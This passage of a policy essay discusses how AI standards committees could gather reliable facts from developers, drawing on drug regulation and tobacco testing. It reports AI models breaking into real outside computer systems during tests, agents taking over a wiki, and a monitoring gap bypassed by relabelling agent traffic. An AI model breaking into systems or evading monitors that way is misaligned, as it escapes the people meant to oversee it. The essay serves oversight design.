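An AI regulator or standards committee could likewise fix the test first and then ask for the raw records. Suppose a developer runs the 50 hacking exercises itself and reports that its model completed 12, well below the limit of 20. If a disclosure duty required the developer to hand over a log of every attempt, a reviewer might find that the testing software crashed during 15 of them. The model would then have completed 12 of 35 valid attempts, or 34 per cent instead of 24, and the developer would have to repeat the 15 that crashed.

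The findings on conflicted advisers need more care when applied to AI standards. Pham-Kanter found no clear bias among people with ties to several companies, but their committees were judging one company's product, while an AI standard applies to every developer. A consultant who works for five developers has no reason to prefer one over another, but may still want a lenient limit because all five would benefit. The Hopveus judgment also concerned a single company's application. Its reasoning would count against letting a Google engineer help decide whether an OpenAI model is safe to release, but much less against letting the same engineer help write a test for all models.

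The biggest difference is that most AI developers don't need anyone's approval before a release, even under the AI Act. They can usually withhold a test result and still launch on schedule, whereas a drug company that withholds a trial result risks losing the right to sell its product.

Reviewers of AI also lack agreed endpoints. Doctors have a settled definition of a heart attack, and it will mean the same thing in ten years. Nobody has an equally settled measure of whether a model makes serious cyberattacks easy, and a score that is informative this year may be useless next year. An approved drug stays the same molecule, while a developer may update its model several times a year.

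Checking for fraud would also be harder, because a developer that tests its own model usually holds the only logs, while FDA inspectors can consult records that hospitals keep. Regular tests by outsiders would create a second set of records.

All of this takes staff. The FDA's drug centre employs thousands of people, including doctors and statisticians who have spent years learning to find the weak points in a company's analysis. No AI regulator has a comparable staff, though developers could easily afford the fees to fund one. If the drug industry is any guide, developers would then expect a say in how quickly the reviewers worked.

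## Tobacco: an industry kept out of the rules on its own product

The FDA makes the decision itself but gets most of its evidence from drug companies. Tobacco control comes closer to excluding the industry entirely. Under a treaty, governments must protect their tobacco policies from the industry, and public laboratories have written their own methods for testing cigarettes without tobacco companies taking part. They did so because the industry had dominated the committee that developed the previous test, which the EU still uses.

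### How a machine smokes a cigarette

Under EU law, the smoke from one cigarette may contain at most 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide. Laboratories check this with a smoking machine that follows an ISO standard, drawing a 35-millilitre puff from the cigarette once a minute. The method resembles one that the US Federal Trade Commission adopted in 1967 to compare brands under identical conditions, not to measure what a person inhales.

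Many filters have tiny ventilation holes that let in air and dilute the smoke when the machine draws on the cigarette, but a smoker's fingers and lips cover some of these holes. The World Health Organization explains in an information sheet (WHO, 2020) that smokers need a certain amount of nicotine to maintain their addiction, so they also smoke more intensely when the smoke is weak.

Suppose fresh air drawn in through the holes makes up 80 per cent of each puff. The machine's 35-millilitre puff then contains 7 millilitres of smoke. In the more intense test that WHO recommends, technicians seal the holes and the machine takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds. Each puff is then all smoke, almost eight times as much as before, and the machine takes twice as many puffs a minute.

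The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, ran the intense test on every filter cigarette sold in the Netherlands. As RIVM's *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023) reports, tar was 1.7 to 17 times as high as the ISO figure that the manufacturer had declared, nicotine 1.2 to 11 times and carbon monoxide 2 to 15 times. Every brand exceeded the legal limits for tar and carbon monoxide. Four of the brands show how much depends on the method (all figures are milligrams per cigarette):

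| Brand | Tar, ISO | Tar, intense | Nicotine, ISO | Nicotine, intense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Red | 10 | 28 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Marlboro Gold | 8 | 22 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Karelia S crème | 3 | 30 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Marlboro Prime | 1 | 17 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Karelia S crème yields less than a third as much tar as Marlboro Red on the ISO test, but slightly more than Marlboro Red on the intense test. This is evidence against the usual defense of the ISO test, which is that it at least ranks the brands.

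The intense figures do not show a smoker's true dose either. WHO warns that no machine can represent all human smoking and that its own methods do not measure a person's exposure. In an earlier test of 100 brands with a similar Canadian method, RIVM (2023) got 26 milligrams of tar from Marlboro Prime, not 17. But sealing the holes does stop a manufacturer from lowering the result by adding more holes.

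### The committee behind the test

ISO set up its tobacco committee in 1968. Most of the committee's methods came from CORESTA, a research organisation dominated by tobacco companies. CORESTA's scientists developed a method, tested it in several laboratories and passed it to ISO for adoption. In 1993 a Philip Morris employee estimated that industry made up about 80 per cent of the committee, and advised doing all the technical work in CORESTA and then having ISO endorse it. Only seven of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 meeting said they represented a national standards body. By 2001 the committee's chair was a former Imperial Tobacco employee credited with inventing a type of ventilated filter.

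Government laboratories could take part, but CORESTA preferred to involve them late. When some wanted to join the experiments on roll-your-own cigarettes in 1996, CORESTA planned to settle the method first and then invite them to help validate it. By then they could have shown that the method gave different results in different laboratories, but they would have found it hard to argue for a different way of smoking the cigarette.

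Competition between the companies exposed the flaw in the test but did not correct it. British American Tobacco (BAT) sold a cigarette called Barclay as having 1 milligram of tar. Its filter let in air through four channels, which a smoker's lips partly closed. With the channels blocked, the figure was 5 milligrams. Philip Morris protested. BAT replied that every ventilated cigarette delivers more tar to a person than to the machine, and this was true of Philip Morris's products too. The companies argued at ISO meetings from 1985 to 1988, then agreed that CORESTA would write a new method for channel filters that left the results for ordinary filters unchanged. Neither company challenged the other's low readings for ordinary filters, because both benefited from them.

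A company could even comply with a new law by changing the test. In 1990 the European Community limited tar to 15 milligrams, and Marlboro measured about 15.5. Philip Morris led a three-year effort to harmonise different countries' test methods. Under the resulting ISO method, Marlboro measured about 14.5, although the cigarette was still the same, according to a 1993 company memo.

These details come from internal documents that US lawsuits forced the companies to release. Independent researchers had already known for decades that the machine underestimated what smokers inhale. The documents also showed what the companies knew about designing a filter that would lower the reading without spoiling the taste. Public health officials needed that knowledge when the committee was choosing its test, but they got it decades later.

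### What Article 5.3 forbids

Countries agreed the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003. Its Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", in accordance with national law. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* describes it as the first provision of its kind in an international treaty.

The treaty's members adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* in November 2008. The guidelines begin with a World Health Assembly resolution that found the industry had operated for years "with the express intention of subverting" public health policy. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *How to Protect Public Policy from the Tobacco Industry* stresses the guidelines' statement that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and those of public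 health policy.

The guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. Governments should refuse the industry's help in drafting tobacco laws and keep its employees off committees that set tobacco policy, but should still require the companies to supply accurate information. This is the strictest exclusion in public health, and it covers three of the five roles. A tobacco company loses the right to draft, vote or lend staff, but it can speak at a public hearing and may have to hand over evidence.

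The treaty's exclusion of the industry has another gap, because some governments that own tobacco companies still attend its meetings, as GSTHR's *Tobacco harm reduction and the FCTC* points out. China's state company alone accounts for 46 per cent of global cigarette sales. GSTHR, which promotes less harmful nicotine products, also complains that the meetings bar anyone with a link to the multinational companies, however old or slight. If that is right, the treaty loses some experts who no longer have much of a conflict of interest.

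### Fourteen years of laboratory work

WHO established the Tobacco Laboratory Network (TobLabNet) in 2005 because the industry had so much influence over ISO's methods. Its members are government, university and other independent laboratories. *Cigarettes and Beyond*, from the US CDC, counted more than 30 of them around 2015, across all six WHO regions. No tobacco company representative attends the network's meetings or helps develop its methods.

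In 2008 the treaty's members asked for methods to measure twelve substances, including nicotine, carbon monoxide and formaldehyde. WHO's *Regulation of contents and disclosure of tobacco products* (2025) lists what followed:

- In 2012 WHO published the network's first method, for intense smoking.
- Between 2014 and 2018 it published methods for ten of the twelve substances.
- In 2019 it published the method that covers the last two, benzene and 1,3-butadiene.
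- By July 2025 it had published 16 methods, including some for e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, and was preparing to validate another.

The network took eleven years to finish the original list, or fourteen from its founding. It isn't clear how much faster it would have been with the industry's help. The industry was not quick either. CORESTA published its first smoking method in 1969, but ISO did not have a harmonised one until 1991.

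TobLabNet also built on existing methods. Its intense method uses the smoking machine described in the ISO standard, but changes the puff size, the time between puffs and the treatment of the filter's ventilation holes. WHO acknowledges that the principles of some ISO methods guided its own, and rightly says that this gave the industry no part in the work. Anyone can use a published method, including people who exclude those who wrote it. In *Mandated lowering of toxicants in cigarette smoke* (2008), Burns, Dybing and colleagues, who were advising WHO, even used data on Philip Morris's international brands to compare smoking regimes.

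The network has had more trouble keeping up with new products. WHO published its first method for heated tobacco in 2023, when the market for it was already worth an estimated $28.4 billion. Companies have also got round bans on flavoured cigarettes by selling the flavour separately, for instance on a card that the smoker slips into the packet. A laboratory can analyse the card once it is on sale, but only the company knows about it beforehand.

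Governments could demand more of this knowledge. Half of WHO's member states require manufacturers to disclose what is in a cigarette, but only 36 per cent require the smoke to be tested, and only 19 per cent require manufacturers to report design features such as ventilation. WHO's *Tobacco product regulation* (2018) says that most countries hesitate to regulate the product at all, partly because it is technically complex. Money should be less of an obstacle, because governments can charge manufacturers for the tests.

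### The EU keeps the old test

A better method makes no difference if the law still requires the old one. The EU adopted its current tobacco directive in April 2014, two years after WHO published the intense method, and still required laboratories to use the ISO method.

In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the country's product safety authority to enforce the EU limits for cigarettes as people actually smoke them. The authority refused, and a court in Rotterdam referred the dispute to the Court of Justice (case C-160/20), asking, among other things, whether the directive was compatible with Article 5.3.

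The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 5.3 does not prohibit all industry participation (summarised in *Filter cigarettes*, 2022). The article is meant only to stop the industry's interests from influencing tobacco policy, so the "mere fact" that companies helped to write the ISO standards did not make the directive invalid. The court would not consider the studies the Dutch judges had mentioned, because they appeared after the EU adopted the directive.

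The court was stricter about an expert's conflict of interest in the Hopveus case two years later, but that case concerned a single drug, and the court gives legislators much more freedom to make technical choices. Anyone who wants to overturn a law because an industry helped write the standard behind it will need to prove more than the industry's presence at the meetings.

The 2022 judgment still left the foundation one argument. The EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal, so they bound companies, which could obtain them, but not the general public. That November the Rotterdam court found "strong indications" that cigarettes on sale broke the limits, and gave the authority six weeks to start enforcing the law properly, according to DutchNews (2022). The court ruled that the ISO method was inconsistent with the directive because it took too little account of blocked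 filters.

The authority appealed, and the official notice of *Case C-155/24, Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) lists Philip Morris and BAT companies on the same side. In April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that the foundation could no longer insist on another test, because it had in fact seen the standards. The public must have free access to standards like these, at the EU's expense, according to the Court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). TabakNee, a Dutch anti-tobacco site, concluded in *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* that only the European Commission could now end the practice.

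### Should AI developers get the same treatment?

Several people have compared technology companies with tobacco companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, argued that large technology firms fund academic research for some of the same reasons tobacco firms did, such as improving their image and influencing which questions scientists study. The paper called for universities to reconsider the terms on which they take the money, a much milder remedy than Article 5.3. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned in a 2025 television interview that AI companies could end up like cigarette makers that knew about dangers and kept quiet.

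The history of the smoking machine supports a narrower comparison. A company that knows how a test works can design a product that does well in the test and worse in use. A developer could tune its face-matching software to the well-lit photographs in the test, just as cigarette makers put holes where the machine would leave them open. This tuning would be easier if the developer had chosen the photographs.

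In other respects, AI is a poor match for tobacco. Governments want people to smoke less, and WHO attributes more than seven million deaths a year to tobacco, so few health officials would object if an ill-informed standard made cigarettes harder to sell. An ill-informed AI standard might keep a useful medical or scientific tool off the market, so the people writing it need the industry's facts more than tobacco regulators do. The World Health Assembly also found that tobacco companies had set out to subvert public policy, and no international body has found this of AI developers.

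A more serious problem is that a test of AI capabilities can be out of date within months, whereas the puff settings WHO published in 2012 still suit cigarettes sold today. A network that took eleven years to complete its first list of AI tests would be testing products no longer in use.

Another objection, that no public laboratory can train a model comparable to the best commercial ones, matters less than it seems to. TobLabNet's laboratories needed samples and a machine but never had to manufacture a cigarette, and an evaluator with access to a released model can likewise run many useful tests without knowing how to build one. But if a committee wants to know whether a different training method would have removed a dangerous ability, somebody has to train a model to find out. A laboratory also can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees or the law requires it, whereas it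 can buy cigarettes in a shop.

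## Structured disclosure: obtaining the facts without giving a vote

Under the guidelines that keep tobacco companies out of drafting, governments should still demand accurate information from them. Standards bodies could treat AI developers the same way through structured disclosure, which requires a developer to supply checkable facts but gives it no say in how the committee uses them.

### How to design a request

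The committee guessed at a limit of 20 in the clause on hacking exercises because it didn't know how well the best unreleased models score. If it asked companies how good their models are at hacking, each would answer in whatever way suited it. A better question is how many of the 50 exercises the company's most capable model completes, whether or not the company plans to release it.

The committee then has to set the test format. Every company should run the same exercises with the same tools and time limit, on a version of its model without safety training. Each company should also report every attempt, because otherwise it could run the test five times and submit only the lowest score.

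The committee doesn't need to know which company got which score. An independent evaluator could collect the figures and report only that the companies' best models complete 31, 44 and 48 exercises.

The evaluator also has to check the answers. Suppose a company reports 12 successes and hides another 18. An evaluator who reads the logs of ten exercises chosen at random has a 0.6 per cent chance of missing all 18. A company that hid a single success would go undetected four times out of five, but one missing success would hardly affect the limit. The evaluator should also rerun some exercises in case the company has forged its logs.

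Finally, a false answer or a refusal to answer must have consequences for the company. A standards body can't fine anyone, but a legislature can. In California, a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million. To discourage silence, the committee can announce that the limit will be 20 unless companies show that a higher one is safe. To get a higher limit, a company whose model scores 48 would then have to reveal the score and prove that its safeguards work, as the theory of verifiable disclosure predicts.

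### What existing rules would provide

Nobody designed the current forms of disclosure for people who write standards, and the most useful information is usually confidential.

| Form of disclosure | What a standards author could learn | Can the author see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation form in the EU code | Model size, computing power, outline of the training data | No automatic right: the AI Office gets it on request and must protect trade secrets |
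| Safety frameworks and model reports (California; New York from 2027) | Companies' own risk thresholds and summaries of their test results | Yes, except for passages the company removes |
| Incident reports (California; New York from 2027) | What went wrong, and whether the model was in internal use | In California, only through a yearly summary |
| Summaries of risk from internal use (California) | Dangers from models that the public can't use | No |
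| Independent audits (Illinois, from 2028) | Whether an outsider thinks the company follows its safety rules | Only what the company or the state publishes |
| Government test access | Scores of some unreleased models | Only what the agreement with the developer allows |

A committee can easily compare published frameworks, but a legal duty to publish may lead a company to promise less. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance. Calvin says it contains nothing binding on models used only in-house. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. A committee that read only the compliance document might underestimate what the company already does.

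Incident reports could fill a bigger gap in a committee's knowledge. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. But the report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, according to the text of the law reproduced by CounselStack. A developer can provide all of that without naming the safeguards that failed.

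The public can't request these incident reports or the assessments of internal use, because the law exempts both from California's Public Records Act, according to a bill summary on CalMatters. The state can share incident reports with its own agencies and the federal government, but a private standards body would have to wait for the annual report to the Legislature. That report is first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will combine the incidents and remove the companies' names, so a committee could learn how common incidents are but not much about how they happened.

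New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical frameworks and model reports, so a committee will not get additional facts from New York's. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, however. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. If that power extends to the contents of incident reports, the office could ask which safeguards failed. But the law firm Davis Polk points out that the office can also accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of New York's, and a company would then answer the federal government's questions.

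Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. A committee might learn from several audits which commitments companies find hard to keep. But if the auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

Government testers may already know the score of 48 that the committee is missing. Their agreements with developers are voluntary, and governments rarely publish the terms. A tester who sits on a standards committee may therefore know that a limit of 20 is out of date but not be free to explain why.

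Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly focus on non-public disclosure. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 companies publish about how people use their models and what goes wrong. It found uneven progress.

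### What companies leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they reveal about their general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

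The researchers had changed many of the indicators and added companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. But the scores of most companies assessed in both years also fell, Meta's by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Some companies had plainly become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its model's training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. The committee would need this information to tell whether a model had solved the hacking exercises or repeated answers from its training data.

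Companies disclose more when asked, even if no law requires it. In 2024 the Foundation Model Transparency Index asked companies to fill in a report instead of relying on what was already public, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 several large developers, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, didn't submit a report, so the researchers had to find the information themselves. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher on transparency, though the more open companies were probably also more willing to write one.

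A company can also mislead by choosing which facts to disclose. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but if a standard imposed extra duties once AI had doubled the pace of research, a committee that read only that sentence would have thought Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold.

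In the same risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the risk report. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers' best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

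A committee drafting a standard on monitoring with only the public version might let companies use a more dangerous model as long as they monitored it. The committee would then be relying on the safeguard that the withheld examples called into question. If the risk is low mainly because models' abilities are limited, it could also rise quickly with the next model.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that used a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and it accepted the report's conclusion only because other evidence supported it. If a standard form had required companies to attach the raw survey answers, any reader could have found the miscount.

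Even accurate figures from different companies may not be comparable. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before when it used Anthropic's own index of model capabilities, but 1.4 times as fast when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that the company's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. A committee that collected an index from each company couldn't tell which differences were real.

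A shared exercise avoids much of this, and rivals sometimes agree to one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR had to leave out very little that was important to its conclusions.

### Questions that nobody thought to ask

A company can't report what it hasn't found. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did in each session. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search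 missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while assembling files for METR. Those files contained a fourth incident, from January.

If a committee had asked in July how many such incidents there had been, Anthropic would have answered three in good faith, but that count was wrong. The mistake came to light because an outsider wanted the records themselves. A committee should therefore ask how a company searched as well as what it found, and have someone request a sample of the underlying files.

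Forms are also bad at capturing tacit knowledge. A developer might truthfully confirm on a form that it monitors its agents, even though its engineers know that people have stopped reading the alerts because there are so many. METR's reviewers have dealt with this by asking follow-up questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For a review the following March, METR (2026) read five passages withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In the autumn, its staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic.

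An interviewer can discover that people ignore the alerts. But an engineer may not be able to explain in an hour how they recognise the one alert that matters, and a committee needs some of that skill to specify a good monitoring system.

### Security, cost and rivals

Developers reasonably object that a description of a failed safeguard could help someone defeat it, and that a body holding such descriptions from several companies would attract hackers. METR, which handles developers' confidential information, disclosed two attacks on its systems (METR 2026). In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both attacks as near misses and increased its spending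 on security.

A standards body with a small secretariat would probably be easier to steal from. It could avoid storing confidential documents by using a secure reading room, where reviewers read them on the developer's premises or on a computer the developer controls. They would leave with only their notes, which the developer would first check for secrets.

That check gives the company power over what the committee hears, so its terms matter. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto their whole review, although Anthropic removed nothing. METR had better terms for its autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table showing which important evidence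 it could and could not discuss. A standards body should insist on at least these terms.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. METR's assessment took a little over half a year of one person's time, and METR charged Anthropic nothing, though it accepted free use of the company's models. The shortage of qualified reviewers is a bigger problem. To repeat such an assessment every quarter at four developers, METR would need eight or nine people working full-time. A small company that makes hiring tools might also struggle with a long form, so a committee should ask it for less information.

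The objection about rivals is harder to answer. Anthropic said it redacted information "that could accelerate other AI developers" from the autumn assessment. A safety argument can easily depend on such information, for example if a company cites its training methods as evidence that it can control a model.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks companies should nevertheless publish much more. Cotra argues that companies need to understand one another's safety practices well enough to copy them, and that they learn mostly from what their competitors publish, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists also need the evidence to join discussions about standards and to judge whether an evaluator has done a good job. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, adds that companies' claims about losing control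 of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify.

This is a good argument for publishing how well safeguards work, but a much weaker one for publishing how to train a stronger model. Where the two are hard to separate, aggregated figures are often enough for a committee. But there are very few frontier developers, and if only two contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. For this reason, statistical offices commonly withhold totals based on fewer than three companies.

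Some critics doubt that outside evaluators are independent enough. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR acknowledges the social ties and shares a building with some AI company employees. Its published reviews are critical enough to suggest that it isn't simply protecting Anthropic, but its access depends on the company's permission. A legal right of access would remove that dependence, as would a rule that the regulator, not the developer, chooses the evaluator.

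### A request about break-ins

Suppose a committee has to decide which break-ins by AI models a developer must report. New York's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, it includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The four break-ins that Anthropic found would probably not count, because the company's account mentions no injuries. But a duty to report every sign of internet access would be far too broad. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, the first stage flagged 9.2 million, and the company found no further incident of similar severity.

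The committee needs to know how many events fall between these extremes, so it sends every frontier developer this imagined request:

> For the past year, state how many times a model, acting without permission in testing or in use, (a) tried to enter an outside computer system and failed, (b) entered one but changed and copied nothing, or (c) entered one and changed or copied something. State how many transcripts you hold, how many you searched, and how you chose them.

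The request asks for counts and leaves out the methods of attack, so a leak would not help a hacker much. Each company sends its answer to an independent evaluator. To check the search, the evaluator plants 50 made-up break-ins among the transcripts that the company is about to search, and counts how many the company finds. Two of the answers might look like this:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
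| Failed break-ins reported | 40 | 4 |
| Transcripts searched | All | 5%, chosen at random |
| Planted cases found | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Estimated true number | 44 | 200 |

Company A found 90 per cent of the planted cases, so its 40 reported attempts suggest a true number of about 44. Company B searched one transcript in twenty and found only 40 per cent of the planted cases there, so its four reported attempts suggest 4 ÷ (0.05 × 0.4), or 200. Company B therefore may have had more than four times as many attempts as Company A, although it reported a tenth as many. This estimate is rough because it rests on only four cases, and the true figure could easily be as low as 55 or as high as 510. The committee could ask Company B to search more transcripts before relying on the estimate.

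Suppose five companies answer, and the evaluator's corrected totals are 600 failed attempts, 24 successful entries that changed nothing and 6 that changed or copied something. If the authority that receives the reports can investigate about 50 a year, it can handle a report on each of the 30 successful entries. A report on each failed attempt would overwhelm it, but failed attempts show which safeguards are under strain, so the standard could require a quarterly count of them instead.

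The standard also needs a deadline. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known for many months before telling the public that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki. Developers could comment on the deadline and the threshold like anyone else, but a company that called the threshold unworkable would have to explain why it couldn't write roughly six reports a year.

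## Secondments and hiring: moving people instead of documents

An engineer may recognise the one alert that matters without being able to explain how. If that engineer worked at a standards body for a few months, its staff could show them draft monitoring tests and ask which were too easy to fool.

People also notice things that nobody thought to put on a form. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the system that monitors the company's AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) explains that the system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic, which then bypassed monitoring entirely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. If a committee's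 form had asked what share of Claude Code traffic Anthropic monitors, a truthful answer of 100 per cent would not have revealed the gap.

A public body can get this kind of knowledge by borrowing a company's engineer, hiring one who has left, or taking part-time advice from someone still in industry. An outsider can also work inside the company, as METR's employee did.

### Borrowing an engineer

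The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) has provided for temporary postings in the United States since 1970, but AI companies can't use it. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, the federal regulations, allows exchanges with state, local and tribal governments, universities and "other eligible organizations", a category that covers certain nonprofits, associations of public officials and federally funded research centres. Before certifying an organisation, the Department of the Interior asks for its articles of incorporation and proof of its non-profit status, according to the department's *IPA Mobility Program Crosswalk and Checklist*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a stated public purpose but is still a for-profit company.

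A university researcher could come, and perhaps someone from a nonprofit evaluator could too. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *IPA Toolkit*, the person must have worked for their employer in a career position for at least 90 days. An engineer who left OpenAI for a permanent university job could therefore qualify about three months later, with most of their skills intact. The posting can last two years and be extended by up to two more, according to PolicyRisk's *OPM Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignments*. The agency can pay all, part or none of the person's salary, as the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* explains. The researcher then goes back to the university. Only federal employees posted elsewhere must return to the government afterwards, for as long as they were away.

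The European Commission makes a similar distinction. Its "seconded national experts" normally come from public administrations, which keep paying their salaries while the Commission adds an allowance.

Opening the American programme to companies would not be enough. US criminal law bars federal officials, including people on IPA postings, from working on matters that affect their home employer's finances, unless they get a waiver. A Google engineer would probably need a waiver to help write a standard for frontier models, the task the agency would have wanted them for.

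Private standards bodies have more freedom, and in a way they already borrow engineers. Microsoft pays the salary of its employee who edits a draft for JTC 21. A true secondee would differ mainly in working full-time for the standards body, which would assign their work. The company would then find it harder to choose which clauses its best people work on.

The return is more awkward, because after six months the engineer goes back to the company knowing which requirements are coming and perhaps what rivals have admitted about their safeguards. The body can keep rivals' confidential figures from the secondee, but then it can't ask the secondee whether they are plausible. An engineer who hopes for promotion may also hesitate to propose a requirement that would delay their employer's next model.

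### Hiring people who have left

Governments have recruited several former employees of AI companies, who no longer have to please a manager at their old company. At the UK's AI Security Institute, chief scientist Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and chief technology officer Jade Leung came from OpenAI. In 2024 NIST's AI safety institute appointed Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment research at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety.

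Few can follow them without taking a large pay cut. In 2025 the UK institute advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year and had more than 100 technical staff. The standard US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 that year, and NIST's own pay bands have a similar ceiling. The federal maximum is about a quarter of the $800,000 that Mueller and Yoo gave as the top of the market for a new AI PhD. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technologists.

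These recruits care about more than money, or the UK institute could not have hired so many. But their knowledge of particular models soon goes out of date, so a public body needs new people regularly. Some of its staff will also leave for the companies they deal with.

### Does the revolving door make officials lenient?

An official who hopes to work for a company may treat it gently. The best evidence comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links more than a million patent applications to the examiners who handled them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Most of these firms are law firms that file applications for inventors. The office assigns applications within each technical unit more or less at random, so an examiner can't simply pick the easy ones from a favoured firm.

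Patent examiners who later left to work for a firm had granted it 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents than they otherwise would have. Patents granted to a future employer also received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker inventions through.

Examiners might have joined firms because they liked their work, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that could have hired an examiner but never did. Grant rates were 6.2 to 11 per cent higher for firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near the university where they had studied, which is where such people tend to look for work, while examiners who stayed were not. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. These findings together are hard to explain unless some examiners were trying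 to please future employers, or at least not to annoy them.

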